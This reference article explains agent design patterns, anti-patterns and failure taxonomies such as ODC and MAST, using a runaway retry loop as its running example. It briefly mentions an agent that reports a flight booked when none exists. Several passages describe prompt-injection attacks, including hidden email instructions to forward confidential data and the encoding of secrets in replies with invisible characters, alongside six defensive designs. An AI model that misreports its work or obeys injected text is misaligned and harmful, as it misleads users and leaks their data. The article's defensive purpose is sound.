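# Design pattern catalogues and failure taxonomies in AI agent safety

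## What patterns, anti-patterns and failure taxonomies are

Design pattern catalogues and failure taxonomies are two kinds of reference list for engineers who build AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, usually through software tools. A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem. An anti-pattern is a named, common solution that tends to cause harm, together with a better alternative. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system or component fails to meet its requirements. A failure taxonomy is an organised set of failure modes, with definitions and rules for classifying cases. Both kinds of list are older than AI agents. Programmers adopted patterns from architecture in the 1990s, when safety engineers were already listing failure modes in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

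### One failure, three descriptions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent runs the project's tests through a tool to check its work, and the call times out. It repeats the call with the same arguments and keeps getting the same timeout. Each attempt costs money because the model reads the whole conversation so far before choosing the next step, and each failed attempt makes that conversation longer. After hundreds of calls, the agent has used up the budget without fixing the bug.

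An engineer with a pattern catalogue would notice that the design lacks a retry limit with escalation, under which the agent stops after a few failed attempts and asks a person what to do. A code reviewer who knows the anti-patterns would recognise an unbounded loop. A researcher who reads the record of the run afterwards would use a failure taxonomy to classify the case under a failure mode. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, calls this mode "Step Loop"; in the MAST taxonomy it is "step repetition".

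The example is invented, but code like this exists. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for feedback paths that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such paths in 47 projects. The most common kind was a retry without a limit, which accounted for 17 cases. In one project, a planner requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it gets one it can parse and accept. The code discards the parser's errors and sets no retry cap, timeout or token budget, so it keeps calling the model for as long as the plans are malformed.

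Forty-seven projects in 6,549 is under one percent, though the true share is probably somewhat higher. The team's tool missed seven loops that they found by checking the alerts of two other detectors. They also left out agents that make no progress for reasons that don't appear in the source code. Because the team only read code, they found loops that could run away but did not show that any had.

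### Agents, traces and prompt injection

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. For diagnosis, it helps to separate the model from the harness, as the AI developer Anthropic does in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). The harness is the ordinary software around the model that takes in requests, passes tool calls to the tools and returns the results. When an agent retries a failed tool call, the model may have requested the same call again, or the harness may have repeated it without another request from the model.

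A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Most of the evidence about agent failures comes from people or models reading traces. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes the usual procedure, in which a grader assigns scores or labels to a trace to find where the agent went wrong. A trace can mislead, and Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation. The coding agent's trace has a similar gap, because a timeout shows only that no answer arrived, not whether the test server ran the tests.

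Agents also read a lot of text that neither their developer nor their user wrote, such as web pages, emails and tool output. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. (Security writers call this the indirect form. In the direct form, the user types the malicious text.) The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email whose hidden instructions tell the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. An attacker can also cause a retry loop this way. Hou and colleagues assume in their threat model that an outsider may write a document or issue report to make an agent repeat its tool calls.

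### The parts of a pattern

A pattern describes a solution, when it applies, why the problem is hard and what drawbacks the solution has. "Limit your retries" gives only the solution, so it is advice rather than a pattern. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 patterns for agents in a standard format: context, problem, forces (the traditional term for the competing demands that make the problem difficult), solution, good and bad consequences, and known uses in real systems.

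The catalogue's first entry is the "passive goal creator". The context is a user who explains a goal to an agent in a prompt. The problem is that the user may lack experience with agents and leave the goal ambiguous. The conflicting forces are that users under-specify what they want but expect a quick response. The solution is a component that takes the request through a dialogue interface, adds related material from memory, such as past conversations, and passes a clarified goal to the rest of the system. The benefits include ease of use, but an unclear request can still mislead the agent's reasoning.

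None of the 18 patterns is a retry limit, but one would fit the format. The context is an agent whose tool calls sometimes fail temporarily. The problem is that the agent cannot tell from a timeout whether another attempt will help. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state the main forces: a retry may carry out the same action twice, and giving up may leave the task undone. Repeating a payment does harm, though repeating a test run does not. They count a retry as justified only if the agent has proof that the first call never ran, or can rely on an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the receiving system recognises a repeat and ignores it. In their tests on four synthetic software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second, distracting key as an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt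 called it a "candidate recovery key". Two sibling models got all 40 right. Capping the number of attempts does not solve this problem, because an agent with a cap of three can still charge a customer three times.

For the solution, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three guards: a hard limit on steps, a check for repeated calls, and a check for whether anything has changed lately. When the agent has to give up, it should explain what it finished and why it stopped, suggest what the user could do, and save its state so that work can resume. The guide also writes the check for repeats as a formula. If $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th action (the tool and its arguments), $t$ the current step and $W$ the size of a sliding window, then

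$$\text{loop detected} \iff \exists\, i < j \le t : \text{hash}(a_i) = \text{hash}(a_j) \ \wedge\ j - i \le W$$

Read literally, this is too strict for a coding agent. A single repeat within the window triggers it, and a good coding agent runs the same test command after every edit. The guide's prose version is better because it requires $k$ repeats. Checking for progress is better still, because it distinguishes rerunning the tests on changed code from rerunning them on unchanged code. Side effects such as these false alarms belong under consequences. A retry limit caps spending, but it also ends some tasks that one more attempt would have finished, and a low limit interrupts people often.

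### Where the terms come from

The pattern format comes from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander, with Sara Ishikawa and Murray Silverstein, published *A Pattern Language* in 1977. *An Introduction to A Pattern Language, the Book* describes its 253 patterns, which range from towns and communities through single buildings to the details of construction. Carleton University's *Alexander’s Pattern Language Cont’d* summarises the layout that every entry follows. An entry begins with the larger patterns it helps to complete, then states the problem and the forces in it, then gives the solution, and ends with a paragraph linking it to the smaller patterns needed to complete it. These links make the collection a pattern language rather than a plain list, because applying one pattern leads the reader to the next.

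An early example, from a 1967 manual by the same group, shows how much a pattern's solution depends on its context. House numbers are hard to read from a moving car, partly because many signs lie parallel to the road. The pattern applies to freestanding houses on streets where cars travel at 5 to 30 miles per hour, and its solution is a pair of signs at about 45 degrees to the street, one facing each way. Six-inch letters are enough if the neighbouring houses all follow the pattern, but otherwise the letters need to be twelve inches high, and someone who copied only the solution would not know why.

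Programmers took up the idea, and in 1994 Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides (the "Gang of Four") published *Design Patterns*, a catalogue of 23 solutions for object-oriented software. The following year the programmer Andrew Koenig coined "anti-pattern" for something that looks like a solution but isn't one. The book *AntiPatterns* (1998), by William Brown, Raphael Malveau, Skip McCormick and Thomas Mowbray, spread the term and extended it to software architecture and project management. Contrary to a common impression, the book favours design patterns, and it pairs its bad solutions with "refactored" ones.

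An anti-pattern differs from an ordinary mistake in that it looks reasonable at first and has a documented alternative that works better. The unbounded retry is an example. Many tool failures clear up by themselves, so "try until it works" is a sensible first thought, and it takes two lines of code. The alternative is an iteration limit. Hou and colleagues point out that the common agent frameworks already offer such limits, but developers leave them out, set them badly, or place them outside the loop they should limit.

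### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never reach the user.

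Suppose that the coding agent's harness retries failed calls without a cap. The missing cap is a fault, but it stays dormant as long as every tool responds, which may be months. Then the test server goes down. The server's failure is an external fault for the agent, and it does damage because the internal fault was already there. Avižienis and colleagues call an internal fault that lets an external one do damage a vulnerability. The error is the resulting state, in which failed calls fill the history and the budget shrinks. If the server recovers on the fifth attempt, the error passes and the developer may never notice it. If the server stays down, the error leads to a failure when the money runs out and the developer gets no fix.

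The word "adjudged" matters because identifying a fault takes judgement. An investigator could name the unreliable server as the fault, or the model, if it repeatedly requested the same call. The choice depends partly on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues hold that identifying a failure also takes judgement, because a system can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users.

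The distinction also shows what the retry limit achieves. The agent now fails early, with little waste and an explanation, although the server is still down and the developer still has no fix. In the 2004 vocabulary, this is a "signaled" failure, and a system is "fail-controlled" if it fails only in ways its specification allows and to an acceptable extent. Quite a few safety patterns for agents probably work this way, by controlling how the agent fails.

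### Four ways to sort the same failure

Avižienis and colleagues classified faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault has a malicious purpose, and judged 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. They classified failures from four other viewpoints. Agent researchers must also choose their viewpoints, and four bases for classification recur in their work.

| Basis | What the labeller looks for | The retrying coding agent |
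|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What an observer sees go wrong | The same tool call appears over and over in the trace |
| Mechanism | The causal process that produces the failure | The harness repeats failed calls and has no cap |
| Location | The component or stage involved | The control loop in the harness |
| Consequence | The resulting harm | A spent budget and an unfixed bug |

Mechanism matters most to someone who wants to repair the agent, since it determines which change would prevent the failure. It is also the hardest to identify from a trace. The coding agent might repeat itself because the harness doesn't limit repeated calls, which a cap would fix, or because the tool's error message gave the model no reason to try anything else, which would require a better message. The traces could look much alike in both cases.

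Hou and colleagues sorted the 68 loops they confirmed in several ways, and the results show how much the basis of classification matters. By framework, most of the loops are in two popular ones, LangGraph (23) and AutoGen (22). By consequence, they are nearly all alike, since 65 could run up the bill for model calls and 65 could tie up the model service. By cause, all 68 lack an effective bound, but 28 also involve a retry controlled by a tool's result, and 26 rely on the model's output to end the loop (a case can have more than one cause). The consequences are enough for a manager who wants to know the likely damage, but an engineer needs the causes to decide where to put the cap. Nobody ran the loops, so there is no count of their symptoms.

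Some researchers classify faults separately by type, symptom and cause from the start. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and listed 34 fault types (arranged by component), 12 kinds of symptom and 12 kinds of root cause. They then looked for associations between the lists. For a rule that leads from symptom $X$ to cause $Y$, the "confidence" is the share of cases with $X$ that also have $Y$, or $P(Y \mid X)$. In their example, if most faults that show up as an execution loop are caused by a wrong termination condition, a developer who sees a loop knows where to look first. Shah and colleagues note that such rules do not establish causation.

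Other taxonomies use one list. *Diagnosing with Insights* groups ten failure modes by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, control flow or actions, and puts "Step Loop" under control flow. The names mostly describe symptoms. A single list is quicker to use, but a failure may appear several steps after it began. A loop in the control flow can start with something the model misread much earlier.

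People who work on agent reliability hold roughly four positions on pattern catalogues and failure taxonomies. Some would start with catalogues of design patterns, while others would first classify and count failures. A third group values catalogues mainly as a shared vocabulary. A fourth group, from systems safety, would first model who controls what, as in the STPA method, and only then consult a list. Five questions bear on the choice: whether catalogues improved software practice, whether they improve agents, whether different people apply the labels consistently, whether the lists cover new failures, and whether one name hides several mechanisms. Researchers often measure the consistency of labelling with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

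## The case for cataloguing agent design patterns

Engineers who favour pattern catalogues argue that teams building agents keep running into the same problems, such as vague requests, plans with a false step, tools that fail, and text from strangers in the model's input. Few people have solved these problems often enough to know what works and what the trade-offs are. If those people write down each solution, when to use it, and its drawbacks, newcomers can learn from them without having the same accidents.

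Wirfs-Brock and Kohls (2025) add in *Patterns and their Umwelt* that experts know which problems to expect as well as how to solve them, while beginners often don't realise what is going wrong. Their example is a conference without proper coffee breaks, whose organisers never considered that people need time to rest and talk. A developer who has never paid for a runaway loop is in the same position, so a pattern's problem statement may be as useful as its solution. Patterns also let a designer split a complex design into smaller decisions and combine familiar parts in new ways. A freeCodeCamp book presents its 60 agent patterns partly as a record of other engineers' choices, such as whether to put a safety check before or after the model call.

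A difficulty with this argument is that if experience with agents is scarce, the people who write the catalogues may not have much of it either.

### A catalogue drawn from the literature

Liu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published their 18-pattern catalogue in 2024. They began with a systematic literature review, selecting papers by preset criteria, following citations in both directions and keeping 57 studies. They derived a general architecture for agents and a set of recurring design problems from these studies. They then searched more widely, including company websites and documentation, for real systems that used each solution.

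The patterns run from the user's request to the finished agent's evaluation. Two concern how the agent establishes the user's goal, and others cover how it queries the model, builds a plan, reviews the plan and cooperates with other agents. The entry on "self-reflection" shows how much a reader gets:

- **Context:** An agent has broken the user's goal down into a plan of smaller tasks.
- **Problem:** The model may have hallucinated part of the plan, and the agent needs an efficient way to review it.
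- **Forces:** Inconsistent reasoning lowers the success rate, users can't see where the plan came from, and some goals leave little time for planning.
- **Solution:** The user tells the agent to reflect. The agent works back through its reasoning, looks for intermediate results that misled the later steps, and writes a better plan. It can save the review in memory.
- **Benefits:** The agent catches errors, explains itself to the user and improves over time. It also avoids the expense of consulting a second agent.
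- **Drawbacks:** The review is only as good as the agent's ability to judge its own work, and the extra machinery takes expertise to maintain.
- **Known uses:** Reflexion, an agent that writes itself feedback after each attempt; an auction bidder that replans as the bidding proceeds; and "generative agents", simulated characters that reflect two or three times a day.
- **Related patterns:** The entry links to three others, including "incremental model querying", because reflection requires several calls to the model.

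This is useful because a designer learns when to consider the pattern and what could go wrong with it. But the known uses fit less well than they appear to. The simulated characters think about their recent activities and store the result as a memory, which is closer to keeping a diary than to checking a plan for hallucinations. The entry also doesn't indicate how many errors reflection catches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks in the catalogue still need measuring.

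The catalogue includes a decision model to help designers choose between patterns. It is a diagram that links each design question to alternative patterns and marks their strengths and trade-offs. For example, a designer with a tight budget can have the agent query its underlying model once for a whole plan, which is cheap but may oversimplify a complex task. Querying the model at each step costs more but gives a fuller account of the agent's reasoning. Designers can take the questions in any order because the patterns concern components that developers can build separately.

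### Patterns derived from a model of the agent

In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) object to this "bottom-up" method. They argue that a collection of observed features doesn't explain why the components interact as they do. Many of the entries are choices between components, such as which plan generator to use, whereas the Gang of Four's patterns solved recurring problems in how components work together.

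They start instead from a model of an agent with five subsystems. One reasons and maintains a picture of the world, one turns raw input into structured observations, one carries out actions, and one learns from the results. An optional fifth communicates with other agents. They sort the known problems of agents into five classes and derive 12 patterns that address them. For instance, the "Integrator" validates incoming information before it reaches the reasoning subsystem, and the "Controller" continuously checks the agent's behaviour against ethical principles.

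Modelling the whole agent can expose gaps that a literature search misses. The 2024 catalogue, for instance, does not include a retry limit. Dao and colleagues list unproductive cycles among the problems of execution and assign error recovery to a pattern they call the "Executor". However, the pattern's stated intent is to carry out actions reliably and collect feedback, which is much less specific than telling a developer to cap retries.

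Dao and colleagues demonstrate their framework on ReAct, a common agent design in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. They map ReAct onto the five subsystems, note that it doesn't validate observations or learn over the long term, and add patterns to fill these gaps. They find the gaps partly because of the framework they started with, which includes a learning subsystem and so makes any agent without one look deficient. They describe the framework as "primarily conceptual" and leave measurement to future work. Deriving patterns from theory therefore gives a better reason to expect a complete list, but no better evidence that the patterns work.

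### Six designs against prompt injection

Catalogue writers have mostly answered prompt injection with filters. The "multimodal guardrails" of Liu and colleagues inspect the model's inputs and outputs. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes a similar pattern, "Prompt Guard", which scans inputs for known attack templates, attempts to override the agent's instructions, and text in disguised encodings. The paper warns about false alarms. Liu and colleagues list computing overhead and poor explainability as drawbacks of guardrails, but they don't mention that an attacker may get past the filter, which is the drawback that matters most to a security engineer.

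Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, take that possibility as their starting point. Filters make attacks harder, they say, but can't guarantee to stop them all. They therefore assume that injected text may fool the model, and restrict what the surrounding system lets the model do afterwards. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its environment. The price is generality, because an agent built this way can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks. (LLM, in the pattern names, stands for large language model.)

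| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of the planned calls |
| LLM map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer | Distort the answer about its own document |
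| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

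To illustrate the map-reduce pattern, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a naive design, instructions hidden in one malicious file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate model checks each file and can answer only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice, which an attacker could achieve anyway by submitting a fake one.

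The dual LLM design, credited to the programmer Simon Willison, uses ordinary software to pass data between a planning model and a model without tools. Suppose the agent has to find an email address in a stranger's message. The model without tools finds it, and the software stores it under a label. The planning model then calls the email tool with the label in place of the address. It never receives the address itself, so any instructions hidden there can't reach it.

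### An email assistant that plans first

Plan-then-execute is the easiest of the six to follow through a whole task. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message with the information the sender wants, using the user's recent mail. Before it opens anything, the assistant writes a plan:

1. Read the selected message.
2. Search recent mail for the information it asks for.
3. Send a reply to the sender.

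The harness then permits only these three calls. The message contains hidden instructions to forward a confidential contract to another address and delete a security alert. An ordinary agent might obey them, but this one can't because its plan contains no call that forwards or deletes anything. For the same reason, the hidden instructions can't make the assistant write a separate email asking a colleague to approve a payment.

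The attacker can still influence the contents of the planned calls. The hidden text may change what the assistant searches for in step 2 and what it writes in step 3. Here the attacker is also the sender, so the reply goes to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this attack, in which the assistant follows every step of the plan but looks up extra sensitive information and encodes it in the reply with characters that don't show on the screen.

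If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan can fix the boss's address before the assistant reads the calendar. A malicious calendar entry could then change the email's contents but not its recipient. The pattern therefore gives more protection when the user settles more details in advance. It gives none against malicious instructions in the user's own request (perhaps pasted from a website), because the assistant makes its plan from that request. It also doesn't correct ordinary mistakes, such as a search that finds last year's figures.

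Adding other defences doesn't remove the risk entirely. The user could confirm each email before it goes out, which is easy enough on a desktop computer but awkward through a voice interface. Even a careful user would miss hidden text. In the dual LLM design, the model that drafts the reply can still put a secret in it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The plan does have to be flexible, since a request like "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm on vacation" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant hasn't yet identified. The assistant would probably lose the most usefulness on an instruction like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right action depends on each message.

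The drawbacks are clearer in two of their other cases. A file assistant may need to see the result of one command before choosing the next. A database agent that writes its query and analysis code without reading the results can't check whether the data answer the question and try again if they don't. Even a short plan can be unsafe. If the file assistant's plan contains only the commands to find and move files, an injection could still get the agent to put sensitive documents on a public drive.

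These six patterns are probably the best argument for agent patterns, because engineers can check the central claim by reasoning about the design. If the harness runs only the calls in the plan, injected text can't add another, even if the model is fooled by it. The judgements about usefulness are less certain, since they come from ten case studies worked out on paper.

### Anti-patterns and their evidence

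Lists of agent anti-patterns are easy to find and mostly plausible. IBM describes six mistakes in its developer documentation and explains why each one fails and what to do instead. One is passing a legal notice through the model and expecting it to come out word for word. Models paraphrase, so a tool should deliver the notice directly. Another is giving an agent either complete freedom or none. IBM recommends matching the agent's autonomy to the risk, for example with a limit of five calls or ten dollars per session. It cites no cases or data for any of the six.

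The Agent Patterns Catalog, a large online collection, has more formal entries, with forces, consequences and known uses. Its "Hero Agent" is a single agent with one giant prompt for everything. The entry recommends splitting the agent up once the prompt exceeds a few hundred lines or the agent has more than about a dozen tools, but gives no source for either threshold. The only known use listed is "Common in early-stage AI products". For "Perma-Beta", the habit of leaving an agent in beta so that nobody has to answer for its quality, the known use is "Many AI products since 2023". A few entries are better supported, such as the one on invented citations, which points to the 2023 legal brief that cited cases which didn't exist.

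*Anti-Patterns and Composition Examples*, an online appendix, lists 15 anti-patterns, one per row. "Uncontrolled Recursion" is another name for the coding agent's loop, and the listed alternative is bounded execution. The row on pilot projects that use unrealistically clean data includes an "88% production failure rate" but doesn't identify the projects or who counted the failures.

The oversized prompt appears in all three lists. This may be independent confirmation, or the writers may have read the same blog posts.

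Some anti-patterns contradict the pattern catalogues. "Same-Model Self-Critique" in the Agent Patterns Catalog is a model reviewing its own answer as though it were an independent critic, which is close to the self-reflection pattern. According to the entry, replication studies from 2025 confirm the problem, but its only reference is a Substack newsletter. "Infinite Debate" is a discussion between agents with no stopping rule. Liu and colleagues let their debating agents stop after a set number of rounds or continue until they agree, and the second option is the anti-pattern unless someone adds a limit. Readers of both lists have no evidence to settle the disagreement.

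Researchers have done better with "smells", features of code or text that suggest a deeper problem. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) tested a detection tool on 381 source files, then ran it on 692 open-source projects that use language models and found at least one smell in 73.55% of the projects. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) collected bad practices from web pages and used language models to look for them in real instruction files that developers had written for coding agents. Of the files with both conflicting instructions and a fault called "skill leakage", 83% also had "context bloat". That is 1.81 times the overall rate, which implies that about 46% of all the files were bloated.

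Such counts show that a practice is common, but not that it does harm. If nearly three quarters of projects have a smell, either faults are widespread or some smells don't matter much. There is stronger evidence for the unbounded retry than for most anti-patterns because of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed.

### Known uses and the rule of three

Pattern writers say that they discover patterns rather than invent them, so an author who wants to add one to a catalogue has to show that other people already use the solution. The usual threshold is the rule of three. O'Reilly's *What Patterns Are* quotes the saying behind it: "Twice is a coincidence; three times is a pattern." ACCU's *Caught in the pattern web*, a 1990s discussion among programmers, uses "proto-pattern" for an idea that hasn't yet passed such a test.

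Pattern authors also review each other's writing. Before a pattern conference, an experienced author known as a shepherd comments on the draft and often advises on whether to accept it. At the conference, other pattern authors discuss the draft in a writers' workshop while its own author mostly listens. *Two patterns, a study and a message* (Zarras, 2023) quotes a shepherd who told an author that the known uses section described only one instance of the solution and asked for more examples.

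Many pattern papers omit evidence that the solution is general, a worked example, or both. Zarras examined 91 papers that presented patterns at the European pattern conference from 2019 to 2021. About 79% gave some evidence of generality, usually known uses. Only 46% gave both such evidence and a worked example, and about 10% gave neither.

Even three good known uses establish only that a solution recurs. Wirfs-Brock and Kohls point out that such uses don't show whether the forces are real, whether the solution produces the stated consequences, or whether the author has captured what the examples have in common. Bad solutions also recur. Hou and colleagues found 17 unlimited retries, enough to make the unbounded retry a design pattern if recurrence were the only test. Someone has to compare results to tell a pattern from an anti-pattern, and neither the rule of three nor a workshop requires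 that. Workshops do make descriptions clearer, and experienced readers can spot an implausible claim. But Wirfs-Brock and Kohls, who say they enjoy writing patterns, report that a great many are reviewed and published and then hardly ever used.

*Pattern Discovery and Validation Using Scientific Research Methods* (Riehle, Harutyunyan and Barcomb, 2021) proposes surveys of practitioners, case studies, and action research, in which researchers try out a solution with the people who need it. These methods would suit agents well, because all three known uses in the self-reflection entry come from research papers, and a prototype that worked for its inventors is weak evidence of how an agent will work when strangers use it every day.

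### Alexander's question to programmers

In a 1996 speech at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming, Christopher Alexander, whose architectural patterns inspired software design patterns, praised programmers' pattern format as a useful way to share ideas (*The Origins of Pattern Theory*, 1996). But he had intended a pattern language to do more. It should have a moral purpose, which for him meant making human life better, and it should enable people to generate coherent designs. He had seen little evidence of either in software patterns, though he acknowledged that he might not know how to read them.

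Alexander's group had a test for the second requirement. When they wrote a pattern language for a university campus, they gave it to people, asked them to design campuses with it, and looked at the results. Many of the languages contained good ideas but failed because the designs weren't coherent. By the late 1970s, Alexander had also seen many buildings made with his own published patterns. Some had better daylight or a better entrance, but few worked as a whole, and he didn't think more patterns would fix this.

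The agent catalogues do fairly well on moral purpose. Liu and colleagues count fairness, accountability and access for disabled users among the benefits of their patterns, although most of the other benefits are technical qualities, which fall under "efficient" in Alexander's distinction between "efficient" and "good". The freeCodeCamp book has a chapter on alignment, which includes keeping an agent compatible with an off switch. The six prompt-injection patterns protect people from a specific harm that an attacker is trying to cause.

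They do less well on wholeness, despite many cross-references. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* calls itself a pattern language and states which patterns each one combines with. The template in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of 46 patterns, has a field for patterns that complement, require or conflict with one another. But listing which patterns are compatible doesn't explain how to assemble them. *Anti-Patterns and Composition Examples* describes a standard coding agent as eleven terms joined by plus signs, starting "S3 + S4 + K1". One of the eleven would stop the runaway loop. The dual LLM design is missing, although coding agents read a lot of text from strangers. It is also the only one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply to a software engineering agent.

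Their ten case studies come closest to the campus exercise, because each covers the design of a whole application and what goes wrong with it. But the people who designed the applications had also written the patterns, whereas Alexander gave his patterns to others as well. Liu and colleagues mention several research projects that used their patterns, but don't say whether the patterns improved the resulting agents.

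How well patterns fit together is partly a safety matter for agents, because two sound patterns can undermine each other. Suppose a developer gives the email assistant a fixed plan, then adds self-reflection to improve the plan as it works. If the assistant reflects after opening the mail, it also reflects on the attacker's hidden text, and the revised plan may include the forwarding step that the original plan ruled out.

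## The case for classifying and counting failures

A team that picks patterns from a catalogue still has to guess which of its agent's problems matter most. Engineers who favour failure taxonomies would first read the traces of failed runs, assign each failure to a defined mode, and count the failures in each mode. They usually start work on the most common one.

A success rate measures how often a system fails but doesn't show how to fix it. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, complain that benchmarks usually report whether an agent failed "but never why". Suppose two coding agents each fail 40 tasks in 100. One mostly repeats a failing command until its budget runs out, and the other mostly submits code that it never ran. They score the same, but the first needs a retry limit and the second needs a testing step. A developer who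 sorts the failures by mode can choose the right fix, then sort again afterwards to check which failures have gone.

The case for classifying and counting failures only works if the categories point to repairs. A category like "wrong answer" would be easy to define and count, but it wouldn't help anyone fix the agent. Researchers at IBM faced the same problem with ordinary software in the early 1990s.

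### Orthogonal Defect Classification

In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) wanted to give developers feedback while a project was still running. Reliability models of the time treated all defects alike. Causal analysis, in which engineers study defects one by one, gave better explanations but took a lot of work. Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) falls between the two. The programmer who fixes a defect records its type, and managers watch how the mix of types changes.

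A defect's type describes its fix. In a "function" defect, a significant capability is missing or wrong, and correcting it takes a formal design change. An "assignment" defect takes a few changed lines, such as setting an initial value. "Interface" defects concern how components call one another, and "timing" defects concern shared or real-time resources. The other four types are checking, algorithm, documentation, and build/package/merge, which covers problems such as version control mistakes.

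"Orthogonal" means that the types don't overlap, so each defect has exactly one. Programmers make fewer classification mistakes when they have a few clearly separate choices, and each type can correspond to its own part of the development process. If some defects could go under either function or assignment, a rise in function defects might only reflect a change in how programmers classify them. The types must also mean the same thing in every phase and for every product, and together they must cover every defect. Chillarege and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee full coverage in advance. Their list grew from five types to eight as they moved from a trial to production software.

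They were wary of asking programmers which stage of the project had introduced a defect, because the programmers would have to guess about work that someone else may have done months earlier. Programmers can report the type of fix more accurately, since they have just made it. The analysts then link each type to a stage. For example, a function defect points to high-level design, even if a tester finds it in the final week.

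In a healthy project, the mix of defect types shifts predictably. The share of function defects should fall as work moves from design to testing. Assignment defects should peak in unit test, when programmers test small pieces of code separately, and interface defects in integration test, when they combine them. More timing defects should turn up in system test. If the mix at system test looks like the usual mix at unit test, the product has probably reached system test too early.

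### A worked example

The counts in this table are invented. They follow one product through three rounds of testing.

| Defect type | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 24 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 27 (45%) |
| Assignment | 60 (50%) | 24 (30%) | 12 (20%) |
| Interface | 24 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 12 (20%) |
| Timing | 12 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 60 |

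The share of function defects has more than doubled when it should have shrunk. A manager who watches only the total number of defects, which has halved, would miss this and think the product nearly ready. The share can rise even if function defects don't increase, because programmers have dealt with the other defects, so the manager should also check the raw count of function defects, which hasn't fallen. The problem is probably the design, and the team should review it again before spending more on testing.

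Chillarege and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of IBM's pilot studies, which divided a component's history into four periods. In the last period, the number of defects almost doubled, and function defects made up nearly half of them. They concluded that the team had needed another design review more than harder testing. However, they chose the component because they already knew its development had gone badly. The pilot shows that the warning was visible in the data, but not how often the same warning would appear in healthy projects.

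Comparing defects across stages can narrow the diagnosis. If function defects are high at the design inspection, low at function test and high again at system test, the design is still faulty and function test probably missed the faults, so that test needs an overhaul. New teams lack the experience needed to judge what counts as high or low.

ODC also records a defect's trigger, the condition that exposed it. Boundary conditions were the most common trigger for a kind of memory corruption in IBM's MVS operating system, while timing, which many people at IBM had believed was the main trigger, accounted for only 12.4% of cases. Careful code inspection would therefore find more of these defects than testing on many hardware set-ups, at the same cost or less. This is probably the study's best example of a count that changed what engineers should do. Recording the data took a programmer at most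 about four minutes per defect.

### Building MAST

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) labels a defect by its repair, but researchers who study agents often have only a trace of a run that went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), whose categories came from reading such traces. The systems studied had several agents sharing a task, often in different roles such as programmer and reviewer.

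They followed grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers derive categories from data instead of testing a hypothesis. They collected about 150 traces from five frameworks, with at least 30 from each:

- ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies
- HyperAgent, a team of agents for software engineering tasks
- AppWorld, where a supervisor directs agents that each use one service, such as email or music
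- AG2, a general framework, which they set to solve maths problems

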